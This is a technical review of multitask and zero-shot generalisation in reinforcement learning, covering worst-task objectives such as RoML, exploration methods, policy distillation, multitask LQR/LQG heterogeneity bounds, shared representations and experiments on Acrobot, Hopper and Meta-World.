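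Here $q_\alpha$ is the return that the policy does not exceed on a fraction $\alpha$ of tasks, and CVaR stands for conditional value at risk. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives the population objective, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 only the worst task counts.

EPOpt applies the same idea to the worst episodes instead of the worst tasks, which is a different objective. In the earlier example, one policy succeeds in 90% of episodes on every task, and another always succeeds on 90% of tasks and never on the rest. Both have a mean success rate of 0 over the worst 10% of episodes, but over the worst 10% of tasks the first policy's is 0.9 and the second's is 0.

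Optimising for the worst tasks is also easier than optimising for the worst episodes. Changing the policy changes the probability of each episode, which adds a term to the gradient for the worst episodes, and using a value network as a baseline then biases the gradient estimate. The probability of each task doesn't depend on the policy, so the extra term vanishes. Greenberg and colleagues prove that the gradient estimate for the worst tasks stays unbiased with any baseline that doesn't depend on the policy's weights, so standard algorithms such as PPO can use this objective.

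The simplest algorithm in the RoML paper runs the policy on a batch of tasks and updates it only on the worst fraction $\alpha$ of them. With $\alpha=0.05$ it discards 95% of its data, and it failed to learn in every experiment with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. RoML, the paper's main algorithm, instead changes which tasks it draws. After each batch, it shifts the parameters of the sampling distribution towards the 20% of tasks with the lowest returns. In the robot experiments, it still draws a fifth of every batch from the original distribution. The method requires a known task distribution and a simulator that lets the designer choose the tasks.

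In one RoML example, an agent can take a short route over an exposed bridge or a longer, covered route. The task parameter is the intensity of the rain, which makes the bridge slippery. An agent trained the standard way takes the bridge and occasionally falls, while one trained with RoML takes the covered route. This is a little slower in good weather, but RoML's average return in this example was still competitive.

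The robot experiments show the trade-off more clearly. The table gives returns on 1,000 test tasks with $\alpha=0.05$, averaged over 30 training runs. RoML modifies VariBAD and PEARL, which both adapt over two episodes on each task, so these results fall slightly outside the strict zero-shot setting.

| What varies in HalfCheetah (base algorithm) | Worst 5% of tasks, standard | Worst 5%, RoML | All tasks, standard | All tasks, RoML |
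|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass (VariBAD) | 1,072 | 1,259 | 1,558 | 1,581 |
| Ten physical properties, first version (VariBAD) | 1,126 | 1,227 | 1,893 | 1,819 |
| Target speed (VariBAD) | −202 | −184 | −82 | −95 |
| Mass (PEARL) | 1,115 | 1,186 | 1,726 | 1,553 |
| Mass, head size and damping (PEARL) | 800 | 808 | 1,655 | 1,437 |

RoML improved the return on the worst 5% of tasks in all 18 experiments and the average return in 5 of them. The effect on the average varied a lot. In the last row, the return on the worst tasks rose by 8 but the average fell by 218, which is a bad result for most purposes. In the first row, the average rose by 23, less than the standard deviation of 32 between runs.

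Training drew fresh tasks throughout, so there was no fixed sample to overfit, and the method moved return from easier tasks to harder ones. With a fixed sample, the generalisation gap would probably be wider for this objective than for the mean, because the worst 5% of 200 levels is only 10 levels, and a policy can overfit 10 levels much more easily than 200.

Giving failures more weight in training can also improve average performance. In *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2022) ranked the episodes in each batch by reward and gave more weight to those with low reward. In six simulated navigation problems with randomly placed obstacles, moderate weighting reduced safety violations and raised total reward. Markowitz and colleagues attribute these improvements to better exploration and continued practice on what the agent does badly.

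### Calculating the neighbours of a training task

Both samplers need a supply of tasks, but sometimes the designer has only one, for example when there is a single expensive robot to train on. A designer who knows the equations of motion can estimate what would have happened in slightly different tasks. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar, 2025) does this by modifying the Bellman equation, which defines the value of an action as its reward plus the discounted value of what follows.

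Let $\theta_0$ be the training task, and let $f_\theta(s,a)$ be the next state in task $\theta$, assumed to involve no chance. Their context-enhanced Bellman equation is

$$Q_{\text{CE}}(s,a,\theta)=R_{\text{CE}}+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{a'}\big[Q_{\text{CE}}(s'_{\text{CE}},a',\theta)\big],$$

where straight-line approximations around $\theta_0$ replace the true next state and reward:

$$s'_{\text{CE}}=f_{\theta_0}+\partial_\theta f_{\theta_0}\,(\theta-\theta_0),\qquad R_{\text{CE}}=R_{\theta_0}+\big(\partial_\theta R_{\theta_0}+\partial_{s'}R_{\theta_0}\,\partial_\theta f_{\theta_0}\big)(\theta-\theta_0).$$

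The last term in the reward accounts for the fact that a change in $\theta$ also changes the next state, on which the reward may depend. For a policy with Lipschitz constant $L_\pi$, the error in the values is at most

$$\frac{\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2}{1-\gamma}\left(\|D^2R\|+\frac{\gamma(1+L_\pi)\,\|D^2f\|\,(\|R\|+\|DR\|)}{1-\gamma\max\big(1,\|Df\|(1+L_\pi)\big)}\right),$$

where $D$ and $D^2$ denote first and second derivatives and the norms are their largest values. Doubling the distance from the training task therefore quadruples the bound. In a small grid world with a cliff, where Chapman and colleagues could solve both equations exactly, the measured error also grew with about the square of the distance.

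The theorem requires $\gamma\|Df\|(1+L_\pi)$ to be below 1. In most physical systems the state largely carries over from one step to the next, so $\|Df\|$ is at least about 1. With the discount factor of 0.99 used for most of the control problems, the policy's action could then change by only about 0.01 per unit change in the state. Useful controllers react much more strongly, so the bound explains the method but doesn't cover the main experiments.

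For each stored transition, the practical algorithm, context sample enhancement, draws a random shift $\delta$ of length 0.1, recalculates the next state and reward with the formulas above, and relabels the transition as coming from task $\theta_0+\delta$. An off-policy algorithm, which can learn from data that its current policy did not generate, then trains on the relabelled transitions.

In the simplest test problem, the next state is $s+a+\theta$, the reward is $s'\cdot\theta$, and the training task is $\theta_0=0$. Every reward in training is zero, so an ordinary agent learns nothing about which way to move. In a neighbouring task $\delta$, the true reward is $(s+a)\cdot\delta+\|\delta\|^2$, and the approximation gives $(s+a)\cdot\delta$. The error, $\|\delta\|^2$, is 0.01 whatever the agent does, so the approximate reward favours the right action. The large advantage over ordinary training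 on this problem is therefore expected.

The other problems are more informative. Chapman and colleagues compared three agents: an ordinary one trained only on $\theta_0$, one that used the calculated data, and one trained in a simulator of the true neighbouring tasks. For a simulated runner trained at a target speed of 2, the agents with calculated data or the simulator did nearly as well at speeds between 0 and 2 as at the training speed, while the ordinary agent got worse. Above 2.6, the ordinary agent did best. For a pendulum, the calculated data helped when gravity or the goal changed, made little difference when the length changed, and was worse than ordinary training for masses above about 1.6. For a version of cart-pole with a variable goal, ordinary training coped better with changes in gravity.

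In most comparisons the calculated data worked about as well as simulated neighbours. The method mainly reduces the loss of return near the training task $\theta_0$, and the results far from it are mixed. It also requires a task parameter that the policy can observe and derivatives with respect to that parameter, which don't exist for a game level.

### Exploring more of each training task

An agent can also generalise better from a fixed set of training tasks by exploring more of each one. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) shows why with a grid of 25 squares. In training, the agent starts in one corner and must reach an adjacent corner. In testing, it starts in the corner diagonally opposite the goal. The agent stores a separate value for every square and move instead of using a neural network, which could memorise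 irrelevant features.

One experiment compared two ways of exploring. The first usually picks the move with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one. The second adds a bonus $c\sqrt{\ln t/N(s,a)}$ to the estimated value of each move, where $c$ is a constant, $t$ is the number of steps so far and $N(s,a)$ is how often the agent has tried move $a$ in square $s$. Both soon reached the optimal return from the training start, but only the agent with the bonus reliably found the best route from the test start. The other did much worse and varied widely between runs, since it had little experience of the squares away from its usual path.

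Extending this to images requires a bonus for uncertainty that the agent could reduce by learning more. In Procgen, the same picture can have different values in different levels, and exploring can't remove that uncertainty. EDE, the method of Jiang and colleagues, trains several copies of the network's output layers, each predicting a distribution of returns. Disagreement between the copies indicates missing data, and only this disagreement counts towards the bonus. A spread that all the copies agree on indicates chance or an unknown level. In their experiments, DQN with a bonus for total uncertainty did worse than DQN without one.

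On new Procgen levels, EDE's median score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the algorithm it builds on, and its mean was similar to that of Raileanu and Fergus's best method. Unlike the grid experiment, this result doesn't isolate generalisation, because better exploration can also raise the score on the training levels. In the survival game Crafter, EDE scored 11.7%, compared with 4.3% for Rainbow, the algorithm it modified for this test. Crafter generates a new world for every episode, so there is no fixed training set to overfit, and the gain must come from better learning rather than a smaller gap between training and test scores.

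The grid is a favourable case because the test start is a square the agent could have visited in training. *Explore-Go* (2024) calls such tasks reachable. Learning about more squares clearly helps with reachable tasks, but it is less clear why it should help with a level unlike anything the agent could encounter in training. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that more varied training data helped with reachable tasks and with similar unreachable ones.

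Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, explain the second result with a cross-shaped grid. In each of four training tasks, the agent must reach the centre from a different end of the cross, on a different background colour. If the agent sees only the best path in each task, it can choose the right move from the colour alone. If it also visits the other three ends in every task, each colour occurs with all four moves, and only the agent's position predicts the right one. The policy is then more likely to work on a white background, which it has never seen.

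Extra states help less if the agent learns wrong values for them. When Weltevrede and colleagues added random moves to DQN's stored data in a maze of four rooms, training return barely changed and test return rose slightly, but the average error of the learned values also rose. To address this, they start every episode with a phase of pure exploration before the ordinary agent takes over, so the agent practises solving the task from many more starting points. In the four-room maze, this gave lower value errors and a higher test return than adding random moves. It also improved test returns in several other environments, and unlike EDE it works with policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO. Most of these environments require the agent to reach a particular state, so the benefit is less certain for other kinds of task.

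### Copying the finished policy several times

A related remedy, policy distillation, leaves the original training unchanged and then trains a newly initialised network to reproduce the trained policy's actions. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) repeat this from several random initialisations and average the resulting policies. They also train the copies on a wide range of states from the training tasks, not only those the original policy usually visits.

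One theory of ensembles, which average the outputs of several copies of a policy, covers tasks related by a symmetry. For example, a robot arm has to reach a central point, and in the four training tasks its shoulder sits at 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees around that point. In testing, the shoulder can be at any angle, but the right action relative to the arm stays the same. The theory bounds how far the averaged policy's output can vary with the angle by $\kappa$ times a factor that depends on the state, where $\kappa$ is the largest distance between any rotation and the nearest one in training. With four training angles, the farthest test angle is 45 degrees away and $\kappa$ is $2\sin(22.5°)=0.77$. With eight, $\kappa$ is 0.39. The bound is also tighter for larger ensembles, because the copies' arbitrary behaviour between the training angles partly cancels in the average.

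The proof assumes infinitely wide networks and complete coverage of the training symmetries. Weltevrede and colleagues report that the two recommendations still hold when these assumptions fail, and that an ensemble trained to copy the original agent on varied states can generalise significantly better than that agent. Because the copies are trained to match the original on the training tasks, the gain comes mainly from a smaller generalisation gap. Collecting the states takes a small fraction of the experience that reinforcement learning needed. Ghosh and colleagues' LEEP also combines several policies, but it trains them all by reinforcement learning.

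### Regularisation and augmentation

Regularisation limits how closely a network can fit its training data, for example by penalising large weights or by randomly switching off units during training (dropout). Augmentation changes the training inputs in ways that should not affect the best action, such as cropping or recolouring an image. Cobbe and colleagues found that weight penalties, dropout, batch normalisation and augmentation each improved generalisation in CoinRun. Tamar and colleagues' bound on the effect of any single task is one theoretical reason to use such penalties.

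The measured gains are often modest. They were modest when Song and colleagues covered the scoreboard in Sonic and when Majumdar and colleagues added a divergence penalty to their grasping robot's training. A penalty also cannot make up for missing experience. The agent in the 25-square grid had no network to regularise, and it failed because it had not learned about the squares it needed.

These methods are now mostly used together with others. Weltevrede and colleagues tested their exploration phase together with image augmentation, and Jiang and colleagues describe exploration as complementary to regularisation. Chapman and colleagues show that their calculated data is close to a regulariser. In a simplified supervised setting, it adds a penalty on the difference between the learned function's derivative with respect to $\theta$ and the true derivative. This penalty uses knowledge of how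 tasks differ, unlike a general weight penalty.

Augmentation likewise depends on knowing which changes are harmless. Mirroring an image of a platform game reverses the correct direction of travel, so an agent trained with the old action labels would learn the wrong move. Regularisation requires less of this knowledge, but its benefit depends on the number of training tasks. With unlimited CoinRun levels, for example, the deeper network had no generalisation gap for regularisation to reduce.

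## What does sharing one policy cost, and what does it gain?

A shared policy can learn from every task's data, but it has to act in a way that suits all of them. In the one-number example, where $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1 and a policy that picks $a$ earns $1-(a-\theta)^2$, the best blind policy earns 0.917 on average and a conditioned one earns 1. The blind policy's average loss from sharing is therefore 0.083, which equals the variance of $\theta$. Its loss on individual tasks ranges from 0 at $\theta=0.5$ to 0.25 at $\theta=0$ and $\theta=1$. A specialised policy earns 1 on its own task but averages only 0.833 on another task drawn at random.

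These figures assume that training finds the best action exactly, which leaves out the gain from pooling data. Suppose instead that $m$ episodes on a task locate its $\theta$ with a random error of variance $1/m$. A specialised policy that plays this estimate loses $1/m$ on average. A shared policy that plays the mean of all $N$ estimates has an average loss on the same tasks of

$$\frac{1}{12}\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)+\frac{1}{Nm}.$$

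Sharing gives a lower loss when $m$ is below 12 and a higher loss when it is above 12, whatever the number of tasks. The table gives the average loss for 25 tasks. Its last column is for a policy that moves from the shared mean towards each task's own estimate by the best fixed fraction of the distance.

| Episodes per task | Specialised policies | One shared policy | Partly shared |
|---|---|---|---|
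| 3 | 0.333 | 0.093 | 0.077 |
| 12 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.043 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.080 | 0.009 |

Partial sharing does best in every row, but it requires some data from the target task. On a task with no data, a specialised policy picked at random has an expected loss of at least 0.167, however long it trained. The shared policy's expected loss there is lower at every $m$ and falls to 0.087 as $m$ grows.

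### When no shared policy exists

In the one-number example a compromise is always available, and it costs at most 0.25 on any task. In control problems, a compromise may fail completely. Let the state be a single number that follows

$$x' = a x + b u,$$

where $u$ is the action, $a$ is greater than 1, and $b$ is $+1$ in some tasks and $-1$ in others, as if someone had reversed a motor's wiring. With $a=1.2$ and no action, the state grows by 20% at every step. A linear policy $u=-kx$ turns the equation into $x'=(a-bk)x$, which shrinks towards zero only if $|a-bk|<1$. For $b=1$ this requires a gain $k$ between 0.2 and 2.2, and for $b=-1$ a gain between $-2.2$ and $-0.2$. The two ranges don't overlap for any $a$ above 1, so every fixed gain leaves at least one of the tasks unstable, with an infinite long-run cost. Averaging two good gains, such as 1.2 and $-1.2$, gives zero, which stabilises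 neither.

Adding memory to the linear policy doesn't help. Suppose $u$ is a fixed weighted sum of past states and past actions. The combined system is stable only if every root of the polynomial $(z-a)D(z)+bN(z)$ has magnitude below 1. The weights determine $D$ and $N$, and the leading coefficient is 1. If the system is stable, the polynomial is therefore positive at every real $z$ above 1. But at $z=a$ it equals $bN(a)$, which can't be positive for both signs of $b$, so no single choice of weights stabilises both systems.

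A policy that is given the sign can bring the state to zero in one step, with $u=-abx$. A nonlinear policy with memory needs at most two steps. It first applies $u=-ax$, and if the state becomes $2ax$ instead of zero, the wiring is reversed and a push in the opposite direction brings the state to zero. The failure above is therefore a limit of fixed linear policies, and the task is easy once the policy can identify which version it is in.

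When tasks vary less, a single gain may work for all of them. If $b$ is always positive and lies between $b_1$ and $b_2$, one gain can stabilise every task as long as $b_2/b_1$ is below $(a+1)/(a-1)$. This ratio must be below 11 for $a=1.2$ and below 2 for $a=3$.

### From gradient differences to a bound

If a common stabilising policy exists, the next question is how much performance each task loses by using it. Linear quadratic regulation (LQR), a standard control problem, allows an exact argument. Task $i$ has dynamics $x_{t+1}=A_ix_t+B_iu_t$, the policy is $u_t=-Kx_t$ with a matrix $K$ of gains, and the cost $C_i(K)$ sums squared state deviations and squared control effort. Costs replace returns, so lower is better. Let $K^*$ minimise the average cost over $N$ tasks, and let $K_i^*$ be the best controller for task $i$ alone.

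At $K^*$ the gradient of the average cost is zero, so the tasks' gradients average to zero. Subtracting this average from task $i$'s own gradient changes nothing:

$$\nabla C_i(K^*)=\nabla C_i(K^*)-\frac1N\sum_{j}\nabla C_j(K^*)=\frac1N\sum_{j\neq i}\big(\nabla C_i(K^*)-\nabla C_j(K^*)\big).$$

Task $i$'s gradient at $K^*$ is thus a mean of its differences from the other tasks' gradients. If all the tasks' gradients are similar there, each must be small.

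A small gradient doesn't always mean a small loss, because a function can be flat far from its minimum. But a single LQR task has a property called gradient dominance, which rules this out:

$$C_i(K)-C_i(K_i^*)\le\frac{1}{\gamma_i}\,\|\nabla C_i(K)\|^2$$

for some positive constant $\gamma_i$. Combining the two statements gives

$$C_i(K^*)-C_i(K_i^*)\le\frac{1}{\gamma_i}\Big(\frac1N\sum_{j\neq i}\|\nabla C_i(K^*)-\nabla C_j(K^*)\|\Big)^2.$$

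The left-hand side is the cost of sharing for task $i$, and the bracket on the right is how much the tasks differ from task $i$.

The one-number example has the same structure, with $\gamma=4$. For the four tasks 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, the shared action is 0.4. The task at 0.1 loses 0.09, which equals its bound. The task at 0.2 loses 0.04, and its bound is 0.0625. This bound is loose because the tasks at 0.6 and 0.7 pull the action up while the task at 0.1 pulls it down, and adding the sizes of the differences ignores this cancellation.

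The derivation uses only the fact that the average gradient is zero, so the bound holds at any stationary point of the average cost, not just the global minimum. This is useful because an average of gradient-dominated costs need not be gradient-dominated itself, so gradient descent may stop elsewhere. Deep networks also have conflicting gradients, but no one has shown that their costs are gradient-dominated, so the bound doesn't carry over to them.

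### Measuring heterogeneity in closed loop

Computing the bound requires quantifying the gradient differences. Earlier work did this using the largest differences between the tasks' matrices. This ignores the controller, even though two pendulums of different lengths may behave alike when the same controller holds them upright. *Policy Gradient Bounds in Multitask LQR* (Stamouli, Toso and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the tasks with the controller running.

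Under a fixed controller, each task's state covariance (a matrix that describes how far the state typically strays, and in which directions) follows a linear recursion. Multiplying it by another matrix gives an output that converges to the gradient of the task's cost. To compare two tasks, the method builds a bisimulation function $V$, which assigns a number to each pair of covariances. This number must never be smaller than the distance between the two outputs, and over time it must satisfy

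$$V_{t+1}\le(1-\lambda)V_t+V_0,$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and a constant $V_0$ that depends on the spread of starting states. Over a long run $V$ can't exceed $V_0/\lambda$, and neither can the difference between the two gradients. A convex optimisation program finds a suitable $V$. If the controller barely stabilises one of the tasks, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the measure is large.

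Let $b_i$ be the sum of these measures between task $i$ and the others, divided by $N$. Stamouli and colleagues prove that the shared optimum's loss on task $i$ is at most a constant times $b_i^2$. Their constant is eight times the $1/\gamma_i$ derived above, because their proof uses a weaker form of gradient dominance and includes a factor of two that isn't needed when the average gradient is zero.

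They also analyse the path that gradient descent takes. With step size $\alpha$, the loss on task $i$ after $n$ steps satisfies

$$\text{loss}_n\le\Big(1-\frac{\alpha\gamma_i}{4}\Big)\,\text{loss}_{n-1}+\frac{3\alpha}{4}\,b_i^2.$$

Each step removes a fraction of the remaining loss and adds a small amount due to heterogeneity, so in the long run the loss is at most $3b_i^2/\gamma_i$. The theorem requires small steps, heterogeneity that is small compared with the initial loss, and a starting controller that stabilises every task. Every later controller then also stabilises every task.

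In simulations of six pendulums with lengths between 0.5 and 1 and masses between 0.1 and 0.5, the shared controller's loss was below 0.15 on each. For these pendulums, the older measure of heterogeneity was 2.3 million and the new one was below 3. Over 100 random sets of pendulums, the new measure was 99.9998% smaller on average, a factor of about 500,000. On pairs of unicycle models, it was 99.9996% smaller.

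The measure is much better, but the bound on the loss is still loose. In the pendulum example, with the paper's settings, $b_i^2$ is multiplied by at least 1,500. A heterogeneity of 1 would therefore allow a loss of 1,500 or more, while the actual losses are below 0.15. The calculation also requires the trained controller and every task's matrices, and anyone who has these can compute the exact loss by solving two standard matrix equations. The measure is therefore more useful for explaining why a shared controller works than for deciding whether to train one.

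### Noise, hidden states and the number of tasks

LQR assumes that the controller observes the whole state. *Multitask LQG Control* (Toso, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to linear quadratic Gaussian control, in which random noise disturbs the system and the controller receives only noisy measurements of part of the state. The paper stacks the last few measurements and actions into one vector, for example the last 10 of each for a cart-pole. With a long enough history, the best estimate of the state is a linear function of this vector, and the problem becomes a larger LQR problem in which the controller observes everything it needs.

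The same derivation then bounds the loss on each task by a constant times the task's heterogeneity, where the constant also depends on the map from histories to state estimates. The 2026 measure also corrects a defect in the earlier one by going to zero when the tasks are identical. The earlier measure is positive even for two identical tasks if the controller isn't optimal for them.

Toso and colleagues also quantify the benefit of pooling data when nobody knows the system's matrices. To estimate the gradient, their algorithm changes the controller by a small random amount, records the resulting cost, and repeats this $n_s$ times on each of the $N$ tasks. The estimates are very noisy, but averaging them over the tasks reduces their variance in proportion to $N$. A further error, from testing changed controllers instead of the current one, doesn't shrink with $N$ unless the changes also become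 smaller. With the best size of change, the bound on the loss for task $i$ has the form

$$A_i\,b_i+\frac{B_i}{\sqrt{n_sN}}.$$

Training on task $i$ alone would remove the first term and leave $B_i/\sqrt{n_s}$ as the second. When $n_s$ is small, the shared controller has the better bound if heterogeneity is low. As $n_s$ grows, the second term goes to zero under either method, but the shared controller keeps its first term, so training on the task alone eventually has the better bound. In the one-number example, this switch came at 12 episodes per task.

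In their main simulation, they trained one controller on 100 cart-poles and tested it on 50 others. The training and test losses stayed close to each other throughout, and the error of the gradient estimate fell roughly as $1/\sqrt N$. However, this is an easy family for a shared controller, because the masses and lengths varied by only 5% either side of their usual values. In a second simulation, they trained on 300 pendulums whose lengths varied by about 17% either way, and the results on 20 held-out pendulums were also good.

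### What the generalisation bound assumes

The bounds so far cover the sampled tasks. For unseen tasks, Toso and colleagues bound the difference between the controller's average cost over the whole distribution and its average cost on $N_{\text{val}}$ tasks. These are not the training tasks but a separate validation set, so the result is Hoeffding's inequality for a fixed policy, as in the tests on held-out tasks described earlier:

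$$\big|J-\hat J\big|\le B\sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(4/(\delta+\delta')\big)}{2N_{\text{val}}}}.$$

Here $J$ and $\hat J$ are average costs, and $B$ is the largest cost the controller can have on any task. With 50 validation tasks and $\delta=\delta'=0.05$, the margin is 19% of $B$ and the confidence is 90%.

Heterogeneity enters only through $B$, which the paper sets to the highest optimal cost among the training tasks plus a multiple of their largest heterogeneity. The proof assumes that no task in the distribution exceeds this limit and that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the controller stabilises every task that could occur, which is the hardest part of generalisation to establish.

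The opposite-sign example shows how this can go wrong. If 5% of tasks have reversed wiring, a sample of 25 contains none of them with probability 28%. Training would then produce a gain that works on all 25, while the average cost over the distribution is infinite. A validation set of 50 tasks would also contain no reversed tasks 8% of the time. Toso and colleagues call the stability assumption reasonable when the training tasks cover the distribution well, and leave finding heterogeneity conditions that would guarantee stability to future work.

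### Sharing a representation instead of a policy

The partly shared policy in the first table did better than either full sharing or no sharing. Theorists have studied similar schemes, in which tasks share what they have in common but each keeps its own policy. Unlike a zero-shot policy, these methods need some data from each new task, and the question is by how much sharing reduces the data needed.

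In *Sample Complexity of Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, Brunskill and Li (2013) consider an agent that faces a sequence of tasks, each belonging to one of $C$ kinds, without knowing which. The agent explores each of the first few tasks from scratch, then groups those that look alike and pools their data into one model per kind. On each later task, it works out which model fits and follows that model's best policy. The theorem bounds the number of steps on which the agent behaves clearly worse than optimally. When the agent learns from scratch, this bound grows with the number of states times the number of actions. On later tasks, it grows with $C$ instead, with an added term for identifying the task.

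The saving depends on strong conditions. No kind of task may be too rare, any two kinds must differ by a known minimum amount somewhere, and the agent must be able to reach every state reasonably quickly. Each task must also last long enough for the agent to try every action in every state several times, so the method reduces poor decisions without making the tasks shorter. Under these conditions, the algorithm is never much worse than learning each task from scratch, even if the earlier tasks help little.

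In a test on a grid of 25 squares with four actions (100 state-action pairs) and three kinds of task ($C = 3$), Brunskill and Li's algorithm spent 13 of 150 tasks on its first phase, then earned substantially more reward per task than it had at the start. A rival method, which estimates the kinds of task by Bayesian inference, earned more in the early tasks but barely improved. Over all 150 tasks, Brunskill and Li's algorithm earned significantly more.

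Neural networks usually share some layers instead of the whole model. *Sharing Knowledge in Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning* (D'Eramo, Tateo and colleagues, 2020) studies networks in which each task has its own input and output layers, with common layers in between. In the paper's bound on the error of the learned values, with $n$ samples from each of $T$ tasks, the error from learning the common layers falls as $1/\sqrt{nT}$, because every task's data helps to train them. The error from the task-specific layers falls only as $1/\sqrt n$. (The paper's remarks state the faster rate for both, but its inequality implies the slower one for the task-specific layers.) Going from one task to 100 cuts the first error by a factor of 10 and leaves the second unchanged, so sharing helps most if the common layers are the complicated part. More tasks may also require a larger common representation,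 which raises the other terms in the bound.

Their experiments compared shared networks with separate ones of the same design. On four versions of a problem in which a car must climb a hill, the shared network's values were much closer to optimal. Across five classic control problems, the shared network learned better and more stably on three, more slowly but more stably on a fourth, and about equally well on the easiest. They then reused the common layers from four of these problems to learn the fifth, a two-link pendulum called Acrobot. Keeping these layers fixed sped up early learning, but performance soon stopped improving. Keeping them fixed for the first 10 rounds of training and then adjusting them worked best.

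This theory takes the data as given, but a reinforcement learner has to collect its own. Cheng, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, include the exploration. They assume that in every task $t$ the transition probabilities have the form

$$P_t(s'\mid s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),\mu_t(s')\rangle,$$

where $\phi$ is a list of $d$ features common to all tasks and $\mu_t$ is specific to each. Their algorithm explores all the tasks without using rewards and fits $\phi$ to the combined data. It needs fewer samples per task than the best earlier single-task method once the number of tasks exceeds the order of $K/d^5$, where $K$ is the number of actions. With 10 actions and 5 features this is 0.003, so apart from constants the condition holds from the start. It could matter in problems with very many actions and few features.

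The comparison is between two upper bounds, so it doesn't prove that every single-task method needs more data. The saving also levels off as $T$ grows, because some terms in the bound shrink as $1/T$ and others don't depend on $T$. When the agent meets a new task with the same features, its shortfall from the optimum has one part that shrinks with new data and another that comes from errors in the learned features. New data doesn't reduce the second part while the features stay fixed, which may explain why D'Eramo's frozen layers stopped helping on Acrobot.

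In more recent theory, *Towards Understanding the Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning in Decision Process* (2025) attributes the benefit to training the shared features jointly, which narrows the range of models consistent with the data faster than separate training would. Guo and Moothedath (2026), in *Provable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, study tasks with the same dynamics but different rewards. Their algorithm first learns how to collect informative data without rewards, then recovers a representation common to the tasks' rewards and uses it to build a near-optimal policy for each task.

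## When do policies specialised to one task do better in experiments?

According to the theory in the previous section, specialised policies should do better when each has plenty of data and the tasks differ a lot. Valcarcel Macua and colleagues ran an early test of this with neural networks and published it in full in 2021. Their networks had two layers of 64 units, which is very small by current standards, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. But they tested both shared and specialised policies on new tasks as well as on the training tasks, which many later studies don't do.

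### Twenty-five Acrobots

Acrobot is a two-link robot that starts by hanging down and has to swing itself up. The agent loses 1 at every time step until it succeeds, so a return of −80 means that it took about 80 steps. In each task, the robot's length, mass and inertia are each drawn independently, either from 0.5 to 0.75 or from 1.25 to 1.5, where the normal value is 1. The researchers drew 25 tasks and trained three kinds of policy with A2C. Specialised policies each trained on one task. A centralised shared policy trained on all 25 at once. A third policy was also shared, but 25 agents learned it without a central computer, by the neighbour-averaging method mentioned at the start of the report. Agent $k$ repeats two steps:

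$$\hat w_{k}=w_{k}+\beta\,\hat\nabla_w J_{\theta_k}(\pi_{w_k}),\qquad w_k^{\text{new}}=\sum_{l\in\mathcal N_k}c_{lk}\,\hat w_l.$$

Here $\beta$ is the step size, and the neighbourhood $\mathcal N_k$ includes agent $k$ itself. In this experiment the agents formed a ring, and each gave a weight of one third to itself and to each of its two neighbours. A change made by one agent therefore took 12 rounds to reach all the others.

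The coefficients $c_{lk}$ sum to 1 over both senders and receivers, so the second step doesn't change the mean of the 25 sets of weights. That mean moves by $\beta$ times the average of the 25 task gradients, as in centralised training, except that here each agent computes its gradient at its own, slightly different weights.

The table gives average returns over eight training runs. The researchers tested each policy on its training tasks and on two new ones, one easy and one hard.

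| Policy | Training tasks | New easy task | New hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | −82.1 | −80.0 | −163.8 |
| Shared, centralised | −115.6 | −53.4 | −141.8 |
| Shared, averaged with neighbours | −109.4 | −48.8 | −122.6 |

The return of −80.0 reported for the specialised policies on the easy task is probably a misprint. It lies outside the paper's 95% confidence interval of −79.1 to −62.8. The paper also reports that the neighbour-averaged policy did 31% better than the specialised ones on this task. That fits a specialised return of about −71, the middle of the interval, whereas −80.0 would make the difference 39%.

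With either value, the ranking reverses between the training tasks and the new ones. The neighbour-averaged policy took a third more steps than the specialised policies on their own tasks and a quarter fewer on the hard new task. This reversal is expected from how the tasks were drawn. Each of the three constants is either low or high, giving eight combinations. A specialised policy picked at random has a one in eight chance of having trained on the new task's combination, compared with about 96% for a shared policy trained on 25 tasks.

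Two new tasks are too few to estimate the population objective. Both shared policies scored better on the easy new task than on their training tasks, so these figures don't give a generalisation gap either. The confidence intervals of the two shared policies overlap in every column, so it is uncertain whether averaging with neighbours generalises better than central training.

The second set of experiments used Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot. The 25 tasks differed in the robot's mass in one version and in the strength and direction of the wind in the other. Valcarcel Macua and colleagues chose distributions that favour extreme values, so most of the robots weighed either almost nothing or nearly the normal amount. The specialised policies still clearly did best on the training tasks, and the neighbour-averaged policy trailed them by less than the centralised one did. The researchers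 didn't test any policy on new Hopper tasks.

They also checked that their 25 communicating agents had learned one policy. At the end of training on Hopper, the agents' weights differed by about 3% on average, while those of the specialised policies differed by more than 100%. In Acrobot, the agents scored no better on their own tasks than on the other agents' tasks.

The specialised policies may have led on Hopper because the shared policies were blind, because the networks were small, or because the specialised policies had more training data. Each specialised policy trained on 25 parallel copies of its task, while the centralised policy had one copy of each task, so the specialised policies used 25 times as much experience in total. The researchers treated their returns as an upper limit on what a shared policy could achieve.

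In another experiment, on 25 cart-poles, a single shared policy did better than a method that learned a separate but related policy for each task. But the shared policy was a neural network and the separate policies were linear, so the shared policy's advantage may be due more to the network than to sharing.

### A benchmark with two sets of rewards

Much of the later evidence comes from Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for one simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer or putting an object on a shelf. *Meta-World* (2019) introduced these tasks because earlier benchmarks used very narrow families of tasks, such as one robot running at different speeds, and so couldn't test whether an agent would learn an entirely new behaviour faster. Researchers usually train one policy on 10 of the tasks (MT10) or all 50 (MT50) and report the percentage of episodes in which it succeeds.

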